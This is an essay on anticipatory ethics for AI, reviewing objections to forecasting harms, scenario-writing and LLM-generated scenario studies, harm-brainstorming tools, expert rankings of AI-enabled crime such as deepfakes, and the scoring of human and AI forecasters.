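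Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either no headlines or five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation and other present harms. In one experiment, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was borderline statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and a larger follow-up did not reproduce it.

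This is good evidence about public opinion, at least just after people read a few headlines. But Nordmann was complaining about how ethicists spend their limited working hours, and nobody in these experiments was deciding what to research. A grant for studying thought-reading implants can't also pay for a study of deep-brain stimulation. Still, his complaint is not a general reason to prefer the present. The "immediate" harms in Hoes and Gilardi's study include deepfake pornography, and an ethicist who worried about that in 2012 would have been neglecting the present.

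### Users, institutions and untested methods

Technological determinism is the view that a technology's own features settle its effects on society. A forecaster who reasons this way can understand the technology perfectly and still be wrong, because she ignores the laws, businesses and habits that also affect the outcome, and the users who will find their own purposes for the technology. Lazar defends anticipation but finds this the most compelling of the objections to it. He thinks the objection applies to forecasts that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions on its own, and to much of the theory of extinction risk.

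The remedy is to study users and institutions as well, as Brey's application level requires, but this gives the forecaster more to guess. *What is anticipatory ethics about?*, an unsigned post on a website of HLRS, the supercomputing center in Stuttgart, calls this "double forecasting", because an ethicist looking for unknown side effects must first forecast a side effect and then what it will do to people. If she has an even chance of getting each step right, she has a one in four chance of getting both right.

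The post then argues that ethical advice based on a forecast can't be more reliable than the forecast, yet neither Brey nor later reviewers evaluated how well the forecasting methods they recommended had performed. The post's author believes these methods do no better than chance, and would rather ethicists worked on side effects that are already obvious.

The post offers no evidence for its claim of "no better than chance", so its author, like Brey, has not tested the methods. But testing a method is the job of the people who recommend it. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) notes that scientists routinely run experiments on how people behave with existing technologies but rarely on how they would behave with future ones, although ethicists could use the results.

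Some defenders of speculation say accuracy isn't its purpose. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it can bring out neglected values, reframe an issue, and raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. That is a fair defense of scenarios, but a minister deciding whether to ban a product also needs to know how likely the harm is. She can't avoid forecasting by ignoring the ethicists, because doing nothing also relies on a prediction. A school that writes no rule about fake nudes, for example, is assuming it won't need one.

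### Lazar's conditions and horizon

Lazar accepts much of this as criticism of bad forecasting. He thinks anticipation is especially called for when four things are true:

1. The technology is improving rapidly.
2. Little time may pass between a discovery and its use throughout society.
3. The possible outcomes differ greatly in how good or bad they are.
4. People have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

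Lazar thinks AI meets all four conditions, though he admits that the second is contentious. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that new technologies usually take a long time to become working products, which would leave time to wait and see. Lazar answers that a company can send a new model to billions of people in a software update. He says that by 2010, research on predicting which links people would click could go from a conference paper to 700 million Facebook users within months. On the fourth condition, he contrasts AI with human cloning, because ethicists can advise on whether to permit cloning but can't do much about the process, whereas developers can build ethical advice into the design of an AI system.

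The second and third conditions are rough forecasts, so a person has to forecast a little to decide whether to forecast more. This is a minor problem because "may" is a low standard, but that low standard also means few fast-moving technologies will fail the test.

Lazar then limits how far ahead ethicists should look. His "technological horizon" contains the possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know about current AI and institutions. An ethicist working within it considers plausible extensions of today's systems and holds society roughly fixed. To look further, she would have to invent both the machine and the world around it, and she could not influence a machine that nobody is building. The idea is close to Nordmann's "reasonable extrapolations", but Lazar sets the limit much further out. He suspects that even AI that transforms every sector of society falls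 within it, because there is a "non-trivial prospect" of such AI within a decade and it will probably resemble today's models.

Within the horizon, Lazar asks which features of a system, in its likely surroundings, would make a bad or good outcome more probable, rather than what will happen. He calls these features hazards and opportunities. His example is AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision. He does not need to know whether they will stall for years, match a competent person at a computer, or far surpass one. If agents do spread, a few large platform companies will probably run many of them, which would tend to concentrate power further. Lazar offers this as one pressure among many, which other forces could outweigh. His approach answers the charge of determinism, because whether a hazard becomes a harm still depends on what people do.

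### From a list of hazards to a choice

Calling a feature a hazard is a claim about probability, because it means that the harm is more likely with the feature than without it. An ethicist can often be confident of that without knowing how much more likely, so Lazar's method does spare her the hardest estimate. But someone who has to choose which hazards to address on a limited budget still needs that estimate.

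Suppose a voice-cloning company can afford one safeguard this year. It could better protect its stored recordings of customers, or it could make every speaker read out a random sentence before the software copies the voice. If a theft of the recordings would do $10 million of harm and better protection would cut the chance of one from 5% to 1%, that safeguard would prevent $400,000 of harm on average. If fraud through the website would do $3 million of harm and the spoken check would cut its chance from 50% to 25%, the check would prevent $750,000 on average, so the company should build the check. But if most fraudsters use a free downloaded model instead, the check might only cut the chance from 10% to 5%, preventing $150,000 on average. The company should then protect the recordings, even though the list of hazards is the same.

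Price thinks people who have to choose can't avoid using rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. Neither group had many launches to count from, but the engineers' rough estimate was more useful.

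Postponing probability estimates can still be sensible. The company knows more about its customers than an outside ethicist does, and will know even more by next year. If one cheap safeguard deals with several hazards, nobody needs to rank them. But probabilities also enter earlier than Lazar suggests, because "plausible" extensions and a "non-trivial prospect" are estimates without numbers, and they determine which hazards are listed.

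### What is left of the objections in the case of deepfakes

Deepfakes are a good test because the basic hazard was visible early. Once software could put one person's face on another's body, it was easy to foresee that people would use it to forge recordings. An ethicist working within Lazar's horizon could have listed forged speeches by politicians, fake nudes, cloned voices on the telephone, and the liar's dividend. But that list would have supported both, for example, a rule on campaign advertising and a right to have fake nudes taken down, so it would not have helped a legislature with time for only one bill choose between them.

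Lazar's advice to study the surroundings would have helped more. People were already sharing real intimate pictures of women without their consent, and fraudsters were already telephoning grandparents. Neither required fooling a whole electorate. A hazard is more likely to become a harm where many people already want to do the thing and the tool makes it easier, which gives a rough ranking without numbers. Vinsel's advice to start from existing suffering gives the same ranking, so it works well as a forecasting method, though he might not like that use of it. The ranking is much easier to write in 2026, with hindsight.

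Nordmann's objection doesn't apply to the software, which already existed, but it does apply to some warnings about it. A warning that a fake video would swing an election also assumed that enough voters would see it, believe it and hear no correction in time, and a writer could easily leave those assumptions out. Vinsel's charge holds for warnings that dwelt on how realistic the fakes would become, since fake nudes harm women even when nobody believes they are real. Present and future harms competed for attention less than two uses of the same software did, because time spent on forged speeches was not spent on fake nudes of classmates. The objection about determinism applies only to forecasters who considered the software without considering who wanted it.

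The complaint about accuracy applies almost as strongly to a list of hazards as to a scenario. The list is no easier to score, because an item that never harms anyone may still have been a hazard.

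## Writing scenarios to find possible harms

Experts usually draw up lists of hazards from published research and their own judgment, so the lists tend to contain what experts already worry about. Some researchers have instead collected short stories about the future, often from people outside the field, and picked the harms out of them. They use stories because someone who would struggle to list the risks of generative AI may find it easy to describe a bad day at work in 2028. Other researchers have had language models write the stories or suggest the harms directly.

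### How a scenario study runs

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked people living in the European Union for stories about generative AI and the news. In August and September 2023 they recruited 156 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A third were ordinary news consumers, a third content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and a third technology developers. In a trial run, the flat fee of £11 had attracted too many people from low-wage countries, so the researchers set quotas for low-, middle- and high-wage countries.

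Each participant read a short briefing on the technology, then wrote a story of about 300 words showing how generative AI could harm the news environment five years later. The story needed a setting, a plot and characters with goals, and the main character had to belong to the writer's own group. The researchers added this rule because people in an earlier test had struggled to imagine characters unlike themselves. They paid a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories, judged for being creative, specific, believable and plausible.

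The researchers also tried to stop participants from having ChatGPT write their stories. They blocked pasting into the text box and removed 17 stories that raised at least two warning signs, such as a high score from an AI-text detector or a writing time under 20 minutes. They removed another 20 that were off topic, which left 119.

Two of the researchers separately labeled the harms in the same 30 stories, then compared labels and agreed on a shared scheme. One of them applied it to the remaining stories, adding a label whenever a new harm appeared. The team identified 50 specific harms under ten themes, such as labor, media quality and well-being. They also noted whether each harm affected a person, an organization or society, and whether it came from malice, carelessness or the system itself.

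A finished entry gives a theme, a specific harm and the groups whose stories contained it, with sample lines from the stories. For example, the theme "legal rights" includes the harm "copyright issues", which only news consumers raised. Its sample line, "That's my drawing", comes from a story in which a man called Adam recognizes his own work in an AI-made picture. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool with a much shorter format, in which a model writes each risk in under ten words, followed by a category. The tool's instructions give "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good entry and "Creates bias in the system" as a bad one. A developer can see from the good entry what to test and who would be harmed, but neither format records how likely the harm is.

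Poor-quality news came up in nearly every story that Kieslich and colleagues collected, and job losses and fake news were also common. But the groups noticed different harms. Only news consumers wrote about mental harm, including online harassment with fake images. Developers wrote most of the few stories about hacking. Content creators focused on the many ways journalism could get worse.

The researchers also asked participants whether a legal duty to disclose AI use would change their story. In every group the most common answer was that it would help a lot, but 29% of content creators thought it would do nothing, compared with 18% of developers and 15% of consumers. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 40 people. Some participants pointed out that people who forge news on purpose will ignore the rule.

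### Stories written by a language model

Recruiting people is slow and expensive. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write the stories instead, using the earlier list as a guide.

Barnett and colleagues first gave GPT-4 only the names of the ten themes and asked for ten stories on each. The model kept returning to a few harms. Nine of its ten stories on well-being were about mental harm and none were about physical harm, while nine of the ten on social cohesion were about polarization and none were about discrimination. The researchers then prompted it for three stories on each of the fifty harms, and two of them checked whether each story showed the harm requested. Eleven of the fifty harms failed this check, including discrimination, damage to reputation and physical harm. The researchers suspect that the developer's safeguards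 against toxic output kept the model from writing about discrimination, which would mean that the safeguards also made this harm harder to anticipate.

For the 39 harms that passed, the researchers gave GPT-4 the text of the European Union's labeling rule for AI-generated content and told it to rewrite each story as if the rule were in force. They then had 234 people in the United States rate pairs of stories, one without the rule and one with it, from 1 to 5. Average severity fell from 3.66 to 3.27. It fell more for fake news, by 0.78 points, and did not change significantly for education, security or social cohesion. Participants found the stories plausible both with and without the rule.

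These ratings are weak evidence of the rule's effects, because GPT-4 decided what the rule would do. In one story, a label on an AI-written article leads a reader called Mary to look for opposing views by human authors. In another, a journalist called Emily trusts a false article about unemployment because she takes the label to mean that an editor has checked it. Both reactions are believable, but GPT-4 made them up, and the participants rated how bad the harm was in the stories it wrote. The researchers also didn't have GPT-4 rewrite any stories under an irrelevant law, so some of the fall in the ratings may have come from the rewriting. They present the method as a cheap way to brainstorm before running real experiments, and it is reasonable for that.

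In a follow-up study, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked who should do something about the harms. They chose ten harms, mostly those rated highly in the previous study. Forty Americans each read three of the model's stories and, for each one, named four people or organizations that could prevent the harm and what each should do. After merging duplicates and dropping ideas that no policy could bring about, the researchers had 228 pairs of an actor and an action, such as schools teaching pupils to question what they read. Another 86 people rated how far they agreed with a sample of the pairs and how much priority each deserved.

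The first group named the government most often, in 27% of pairs, but it accounted for only 10% of the pairs that the second group rated highest. News publishers and technology companies did better, and bans were rated near the bottom. The ratings also brought out good ideas that were rarely suggested. Only one person had proposed requiring companies to get users' consent before training personalization software on their data, yet it was among the highest-rated ideas for its harm. But people agreed with nearly everything, with an average score of 5.65 out of 7, and almost half of the priority ratings were "high priority", so the ratings would be of limited help to a minister who had to choose only a few measures.

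Some harms also dropped out at each of these steps. In 2023, the news consumers wrote about harassment with fake images. GPT-4 couldn't write a usable story about damage to reputation, and its stories about mental harm were mostly about anxiety over the news. By 2025, addiction was the only harm to well-being still on the list.

### Tools that prompt developers with examples

For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who build prototypes by writing instructions for language models. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms as they worked. To help developers consider harms, several research teams have built tools that show them examples. Some of these tools draw on past events. *RiskLens* (2026) describes one called BLIP, which collects and summarizes undesirable consequences of technology from online articles.

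Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) describe a tool called *AHA!* (short for "Anticipating Harms of AI"), which starts from a grid. The developer describes a planned system, such as software that screens job applicants. A language model lists the people the system could affect, from the applicant to the applicant's family, as the rows. The columns are ways the system could go wrong, once or repeatedly, such as rejecting a qualified person or accepting an unqualified one. For each cell, the tool writes an unfinished story in the second person, along the lines of "you are an applicant, the system wrongly finds you unqualified, and you may be harmed because...". Paid members of the public and the language model GPT-3 then finish each story.

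The team tried this on five imagined systems and collected 4,113 endings, of which only 7% were nonsense or described no harm. People and GPT-3 produced about the same number of kinds of harm, but the kinds differed, so combining them gave a wider range. For a system that polices employees' messages, each source produced about 14 kinds of harm per affected group, and together they produced 19. The answers also varied with the type of error, with more describing representational harm when the system missed an insult and more describing allocative harm, such as the loss of a job, when it wrongly accused somebody. A developer who treated all errors alike could easily have missed one of these kinds of harm.

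Farsight works inside the program where a developer writes instructions for a model. It compares those instructions with news reports in a database of AI incidents and displays the closest matches. It also has a language model suggest uses, the people affected and possible harms, which the developer can edit or delete. Wang and colleagues tested it on 42 Google employees. Each listed the harms of an email summarizer unaided, then used one of three aids on a different product, then listed the harms of an article summarizer unaided. People who used Farsight named 2.4 more harms afterward than before, and those who used a simpler version named 3.0 more. Those who used a document that combined two existing guides did no better than before.

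Seven raters with experience in responsible AI judged the extra harms no more likely or severe than the others, but they barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With ratings that noisy, the test could easily have missed a real difference in quality. The change in how people thought is more encouraging. Before using the tool, most people started from the ways the software could fail. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use it and for what. The last exercise came straight after the tool, though, so it is unknown whether the change lasted.

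### What researchers wrote when they had to

In 2020 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, required authors to add a statement about the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Wang and colleagues summarize studies of these statements, which found that authors tended to cover the same topics, such as privacy and bias, and often gave neither concrete details nor ways to reduce the harm. Other research suggests that many computer scientists lack the training, resources or inclination to anticipate harms. The organizers replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021.

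The 2026 brainstorming tool gives entries like "this method could amplify bias" as bad examples. The author of such a sentence could later claim to have named the harm, but it doesn't identify a victim or give readers anything they could act on. Authors who write this way aren't solely to blame, because they have to guess at the uses of a general technique that might be several steps from any product. Structured forms don't necessarily solve this problem. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom experiment in which students filled in official assessment forms for an imagined video chatbot. The students became more concerned about the chatbot's harms, but they criticized the forms' content and doubted that the forms would work.

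### Who is missing from the room

The results of all these exercises depend on who takes part. One of the Google employees admitted taking "a very American-centric point of view" and overlooking that a government might use the product to monitor people's phones. Several Poles in the European study wrote about disinformation connected with Russia's war against Ukraine, which is close to them.

Inviting the public helps with this, but only for the groups who take part. Of the 119 people whose stories Kieslich and colleagues analyzed, 106 were white and 84 had a university degree. The researchers consider this a serious limit, and add that people from marginalized groups are hard to recruit because few of them follow debates about AI. None of these studies recruited schoolchildren, who are among both the makers and the targets of fake nudes. Adults could write scenarios about pupils, but probably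 not well, since the European researchers found in their own test that people are bad at writing characters unlike themselves.

Members of the public overlook things too. Nobody in the European study mentioned AI's environmental impact, which experts routinely list, though the instructions were about news and may have steered participants away from it. Some participants proposed unlawful or impractical remedies, such as banning generative AI altogether. So Kieslich and colleagues recommend using public stories alongside expert lists, which seems right.

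People who take part in a scenario-writing survey have no influence over the product. They write a story for a fee and never learn what happened to it, while the researchers choose the question, the labels and what goes forward. The research institute Data & Society, whose Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab spent 18 months trying out impact assessments, warns that they risk being superficial "unless grounded in relationships". That means working with the same community over time, which costs far more than £11 per participant.

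### Dull harms and long lists

Writing scenarios as stories favors harms that are easy to dramatize. A forged video that ruins a politician has a villain, a victim and a turning point, while unfair scoring of job applicants is hard to turn into a story because its victims rarely notice it. The European study paid a bonus for creative stories, which probably made this bias worse. Nobody has tested how large the bias is, and public debate could explain the same pattern, since people write about what they have been reading. Kieslich and colleagues think this is why all three groups raised disinformation and job losses. GPT-4 was trained on internet text that includes the same debate, which may be why it kept writing about polarization.

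*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* proposes taking harms from news reports, which could correct for experts' narrow perspectives. This would not help much with dull harms, because journalists also prefer a good story. The grid in AHA! works better for these because it requires an answer for every combination of person and error, so an unfair score for a job applicant gets as much space as a scandal.

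But a grid produces a long list. AHA! generated about 800 harms for each system, and a developer who spent one minute on each would need almost 14 hours. Nine professionals who tried it found harms they would not have thought of, but some noted that they had to review harms instead of imagining them. Duplicates and far-fetched entries add to the reviewing. Farsight, for example, suggested that scammers could use a math tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some users found this silly, while others said it got them thinking.

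Long lists can also discourage people from acting. Farsight offered no remedies when Wang and colleagues tested it, and some users said they felt anxious or overwhelmed. One warned that people have an "empathy quota", so worrying about a doubtful harm may leave them with too little effort for a serious one. The researchers compare this to alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff stop responding because most alarms call for no action. A shorter list would be easier to use, but the tools don't help users decide which harms to drop.

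### Comparing old scenarios with 2026

*Business (mis)Use Cases of Generative AI* (Houde, Liao and colleagues, 2020) describes three scenarios that are old enough for a rough comparison with events. Each begins in 2020 and ends in 2030, and the researchers interviewed six software engineers at IBM about them. In the first, a website rewrites other people's novels so that nobody can prove the theft, and Amazon fills up with books by unknown authors. In the second, an insurer refuses to pay for a woman's treatment because of a faked video of her smoking at a wedding, and other insurers start doing the same. In the third, a tool that fakes realistic background noise casts doubt on recordings used in criminal trials. Each engineer invented their own worst case for 2030 before reading the researchers' version.

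The engineers disagreed about whether any of this was plausible. Some thought such futures were inevitable because fakes would become cheap and people are often malicious. Others expected laws, market forces and detection software to prevent them, and argued that societies have generally been good at authenticating what they care about, such as money and passports. Those who found a story implausible also tended to call it not serious, although an unlikely harm can still be grave.

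By December 2026 the technology in all three stories was available, with four years to spare, but people had not used it quite as the stories described:

- **Books.** Anyone can have a chatbot write a book, and in 2023 Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day as a precaution against abuse. The books mostly come from general-purpose chatbots, though, and not from a site built to disguise one author's novel.
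- **Insurance.** The fraud that insurers have reported runs the other way, with customers doctoring pictures to support false claims.
- **Courts.** In 2025 a California judge threw out a housing lawsuit after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video. That is a long way from the wave of doubtful convictions in the story.

The researchers were better at predicting what the tools would do than who would use them against whom. The engineers also thought realistic speech would be harder to fake than background noise, but voice cloning is now cheap and convincing. The workshop's best forecast was a passing remark by one engineer who, when asked how things could get worse, suggested models that pose as human beings in live conversation. Houde and colleagues compared this to an existing scam in which a caller pretends to be a relative stranded abroad who needs money. Fraudsters have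 since added cloned voices to that scam, but nothing in 2020 showed that this forecast was better than the others.

That comparison is informal, and none of the scenario studies described here includes a systematic one. Kieslich and colleagues call for further work to "validate and evaluate" their stories, but they mean asking experts or the public how plausible, likely and severe the harms seem. This would replace one set of opinions with another. It is also too early for a full check, because their stories are set in 2028 and GPT-4's in 2029.

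After those five years, somebody could sort the recorded incidents into the fifty harms on the European list. A harm without an incident would be weak evidence against a scenario, but incidents that fit nowhere on the list would be informative, because the exercise was meant to find possible harms. The test would be too easy to pass if the labels stayed as broad as "mistrust" or "manipulation", which could cover almost anything that went wrong. It would be better to compare the incidents with the stories themselves, which at least describe a victim and how the harm came about.

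## Ranking harms and putting probabilities on them

A developer who has listed 800 possible harms can't guard against all of them. Most assessors who want a shorter list ask experts to rank the harms. Fewer assign each harm a probability, although that would let them check later how accurate their judgments were.

### How experts put fake audio and video first

In February 2019, University College London held a two-day workshop on crimes that AI could make possible over the next 15 years or so. UCL's press release on the result, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), explains that policymakers need such forecasts so they can act before new "crime harvests" occur.

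The organizers collected examples of AI-related crime from research papers, news reports, fiction and popular culture. They then invited 31 people: 14 academics, 10 officials from government, defense and the police, and seven people from companies. Small mixed groups rated the crimes on the organizers' list and added some of their own. After merging near-duplicates, the organizers had about 20 crimes, each rated on four dimensions:

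- **Harm** to victims or to society.
- **Criminal profit**, meaning how far the crime would achieve the criminal's aim, whether that was money, terror or a ruined reputation.
- **Achievability**, meaning how feasible the crime was with the available technology.
- **Defeatability**, which, despite the name, was high when a crime was hard to stop.

For each dimension, a group wrote the crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on a grid of 16 squares. The grid had one square in the mildest column, four in the middle and one in the worst. This technique, called Q-sorting, forces people to pick out the extremes and saves them from arguing about the order of the middling cases. The organizers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores and put the four dimensions on a common scale. They then combined them:

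$$\text{severity} = \min(\text{achievability} + \text{defeatability},\ \text{harm} + \text{profit})$$

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed and the second for its impact. Severity is the smaller of the two, which keeps a crime that is easy but trivial from outranking one that scores fairly high on both. For example, a crime that scores 1.5 on both sums gets a severity of 1.5, while one that scores 3.5 for likelihood and −0.5 for impact gets −0.5, even though both add up to 3. Burglar bots, small robots that would crawl through a letterbox to fetch the keys, ranked near the bottom partly because each could rob only one house.

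Fake audio and video came first because they scored highly on all four dimensions. People tend to believe what they see and hear, and software could already produce convincing impersonations that followed a script. The delegates doubted that detection software would keep up, and fakes can spread by too many routes for anyone to block them all. Profit scored lowest, since it is easier to steal from a person this way than from an institution. The ranking did not depend on any one dimension, so a different formula would probably have placed the crime high too.

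The category's breadth may have helped its ranking. It included a caller posing as an elderly couple's child, a fake voice used to request access to a secure system, and a forged video of a politician. A group could rate its achievability with the phone call in mind and its harm with the politician in mind. Narrower crimes, such as art forgery, which ranked last, did not have this advantage.

The news also influenced the ratings. During the workshop, reporters covered a new text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release, and the organizers cited the story to support rating AI-written fake news as highly achievable. The organizers admit that some of the delegates' worries, such as election interference, may prove "transient or parochial". The formula is also flawed in counting profit as part of a crime's impact, because profit also attracts criminals and so belongs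 at least as much with likelihood.

The organizers suggested spending money first on crimes that are very harmful but fairly easy to defeat, which are not necessarily those ranked highest. Terrorists' use of driverless cars as weapons, for example, was among the six crimes of greatest concern, but street barriers that stop ordinary cars would stop these too. Fake audio and video were harmful and hard to defeat, so the same money might achieve less there.

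The scores are only relative because the grid requires the crimes to be spread across its columns. The worst crime on a list of trivial ones would still land in the last column. The ranking therefore contains no estimate of how many people fraudsters would deceive, or when, so nobody can check in 2034 whether it was right.

### Anonymous experts and paid bets

Another weakness of rating in groups is that a confident or senior person can sway the rest. *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime* describes a later exercise that used nearly the same four dimensions but had participants rate each crime individually, with polling software. They also rated their own certainty from 1 to 7, which helps readers distinguish considered scores from guesses.

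The Delphi method goes further by letting experts learn from one another without meeting. Suppose a facilitator asks nine experts for the chance that British banks will report more than £100 million in losses to cloned-voice fraud for 2027. The answers run from 5% to 80%, with a median of 30%. The facilitator sends everyone the answers and the anonymous reasons for them. The expert who answered 80% knows that several banks are about to start recording this kind of fraud separately. In the next round, the others can move toward that answer without knowing whether it came from a professor or a trainee. But people also drift toward the median just because it is the median, and a facilitator can easily mistake the resulting agreement for accuracy.

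A prediction market gives people a financial reason to challenge forecasts they think are wrong. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 30 cents, the market's forecast is roughly 30%. Anyone who thinks the real chance is 50% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

Betting on harm can also create a motive to cause it. A market on whether a fake video of a senator will reach 2 million viewers would let someone profit by betting that it will, then making and promoting the video. That may be one reason Floridi and Strait had found no market on the ethical outcomes of a technology by 2020.

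Later public forecasts have come closer, but they mostly cover politics and business. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which lists the probabilities that experts, an online crowd and three AI forecasting companies gave to the same events. It also records which questions have been settled and which the organizers annulled. An ethics team could copy this format for harms from voice cloning. Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts and receive scores for them, covers AI, but a typical question for early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares.

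### A bet on a political deepfake

In June 2018, two years before Floridi and Strait's review, Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. Tim Hwang, who ran an AI ethics program at Harvard and MIT, bet against it. Crootof would have won a Manhattan cocktail if she had been right. According to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018), the video had to be made with machine-learning software and draw more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it.

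The bet had a date and an unusually clear resolution criterion, but it lacked the third thing that scoring requires, a stated probability. Someone who accepts an even bet presumably thinks the chance of winning is above one half, but we can't tell from the bet whether Crootof thought it was 55% or 95%.

No deepfake is known to have met the terms, so Hwang won. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected the American midterms, and Hwang wrote in December that none had appeared in them. BuzzFeed News' *29 Hoaxes We Debunked In 2018* (2018) includes one political deepfake, a Belgian party's fake of Donald Trump, and calls it "bad". The list also includes a doctored video of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, then a candidate for Congress, but it was made with ordinary editing and so couldn't have won Crootof the bet, however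 many voters it misled.

Hwang's other claims are harder to score. In his December essay, Hwang (2018) wrote that deepfakes "may never pose a significant threat", which has no date and can't be proved wrong. He also bet that they would not make a "significant appearance" in the 2020 elections. That bet has a date, but people could disagree about what counted as significant. The threshold of 2 million views was arbitrary but much easier to check.

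Even a clear criterion can leave room for argument. In 2025 a deepfake showed Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announcing new transport rules. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) reports that it drew more than 2 million views, with help from worried Americans. It is unclear whether the video would have won the bet. The news agency AFP debunked it, so a judge would need to know how many people had watched by then, and decide whether a fact-check that most viewers never saw should count. The video might also have failed the requirement about an election campaign, because it was a fake government announcement.

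The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024) presents Hwang as one of a few people who doubted the threat all along. He won his bet about 2018, but a single bet is weak evidence of anyone's judgment.

### Scoring many forecasts at once

To judge a forecaster, one needs many forecasts and a rule for combining the results. The commonest rule is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For $N$ forecasts, it is

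$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Here is an invented example. A forecaster gives a 0.7 chance that a deepfake of a party leader will pass 2 million views next year, a 0.4 chance that a certain bank will report a loss to a cloned voice, and a 0.9 chance that a judge will reject a video as AI-made. Only the last event happens:

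| Forecast $p$ | Outcome $o$ | $(p-o)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |

The mean is 0.66 / 3 = 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would score by answering 0.5 to every question. But three questions are far too few to show skill. If the deepfake had also reached 2 million views, the score would have been 0.09.

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event's real chance is $q$ and a forecaster says $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The first term is smallest when $p$ equals $q$, so exaggerating a risk to get attention makes the expected score worse, and so does playing it down.

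A Brier score means little on its own, because some questions are much easier than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. Comparing forecasters requires scores on the same questions.

Rare harms cause a worse problem. If 100 possible harms each have a 2% chance of happening and two happen, a forecaster who said 2% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0196, and one who said 0% every time gets 0.02. The scores are almost identical, although only the first forecaster gave anyone a reason to prepare.

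### AI forecasters against professionals

Professional forecasters are scarce and slow. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. By 2026 an AI system could often forecast about as well.

Since 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments in which ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions, giving probabilities for events that mostly resolve within about four months. Metaculus's scoring rule uses logarithms where Brier's uses squares, so its scores are not comparable with Brier scores. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

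| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In spring, the professional and bot teams answered the same 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. For summer, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time by chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Choosing the bots carefully also mattered, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

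Other results are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports on a benchmark that gives AI systems and superforecasters the same kind of test. In August, de Neufville (2026) found in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people.

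Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. The firm has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its main objection is reasonable: an AI system that relies on market prices will overreact whenever the market does. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench's market questions, where forecasters are given the current price, and found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, had demonstrably beaten that price. This matters for ethical foresight because the harms on an assessor's list rarely have a market price to copy. Good Judgment also cites professional forecasters' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had nearly vanished by spring 2026.

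Forecasts that take little effort to produce could still change how assessors work. A developer could ask for a probability for each of those 800 harms and read the fifty most probable first. If each question had a date and a criterion for judging the answer, some forecasts could be checked every few months, and the developer would learn how far to trust the rest. Nearly all the frameworks for ethical foresight lack such a check.

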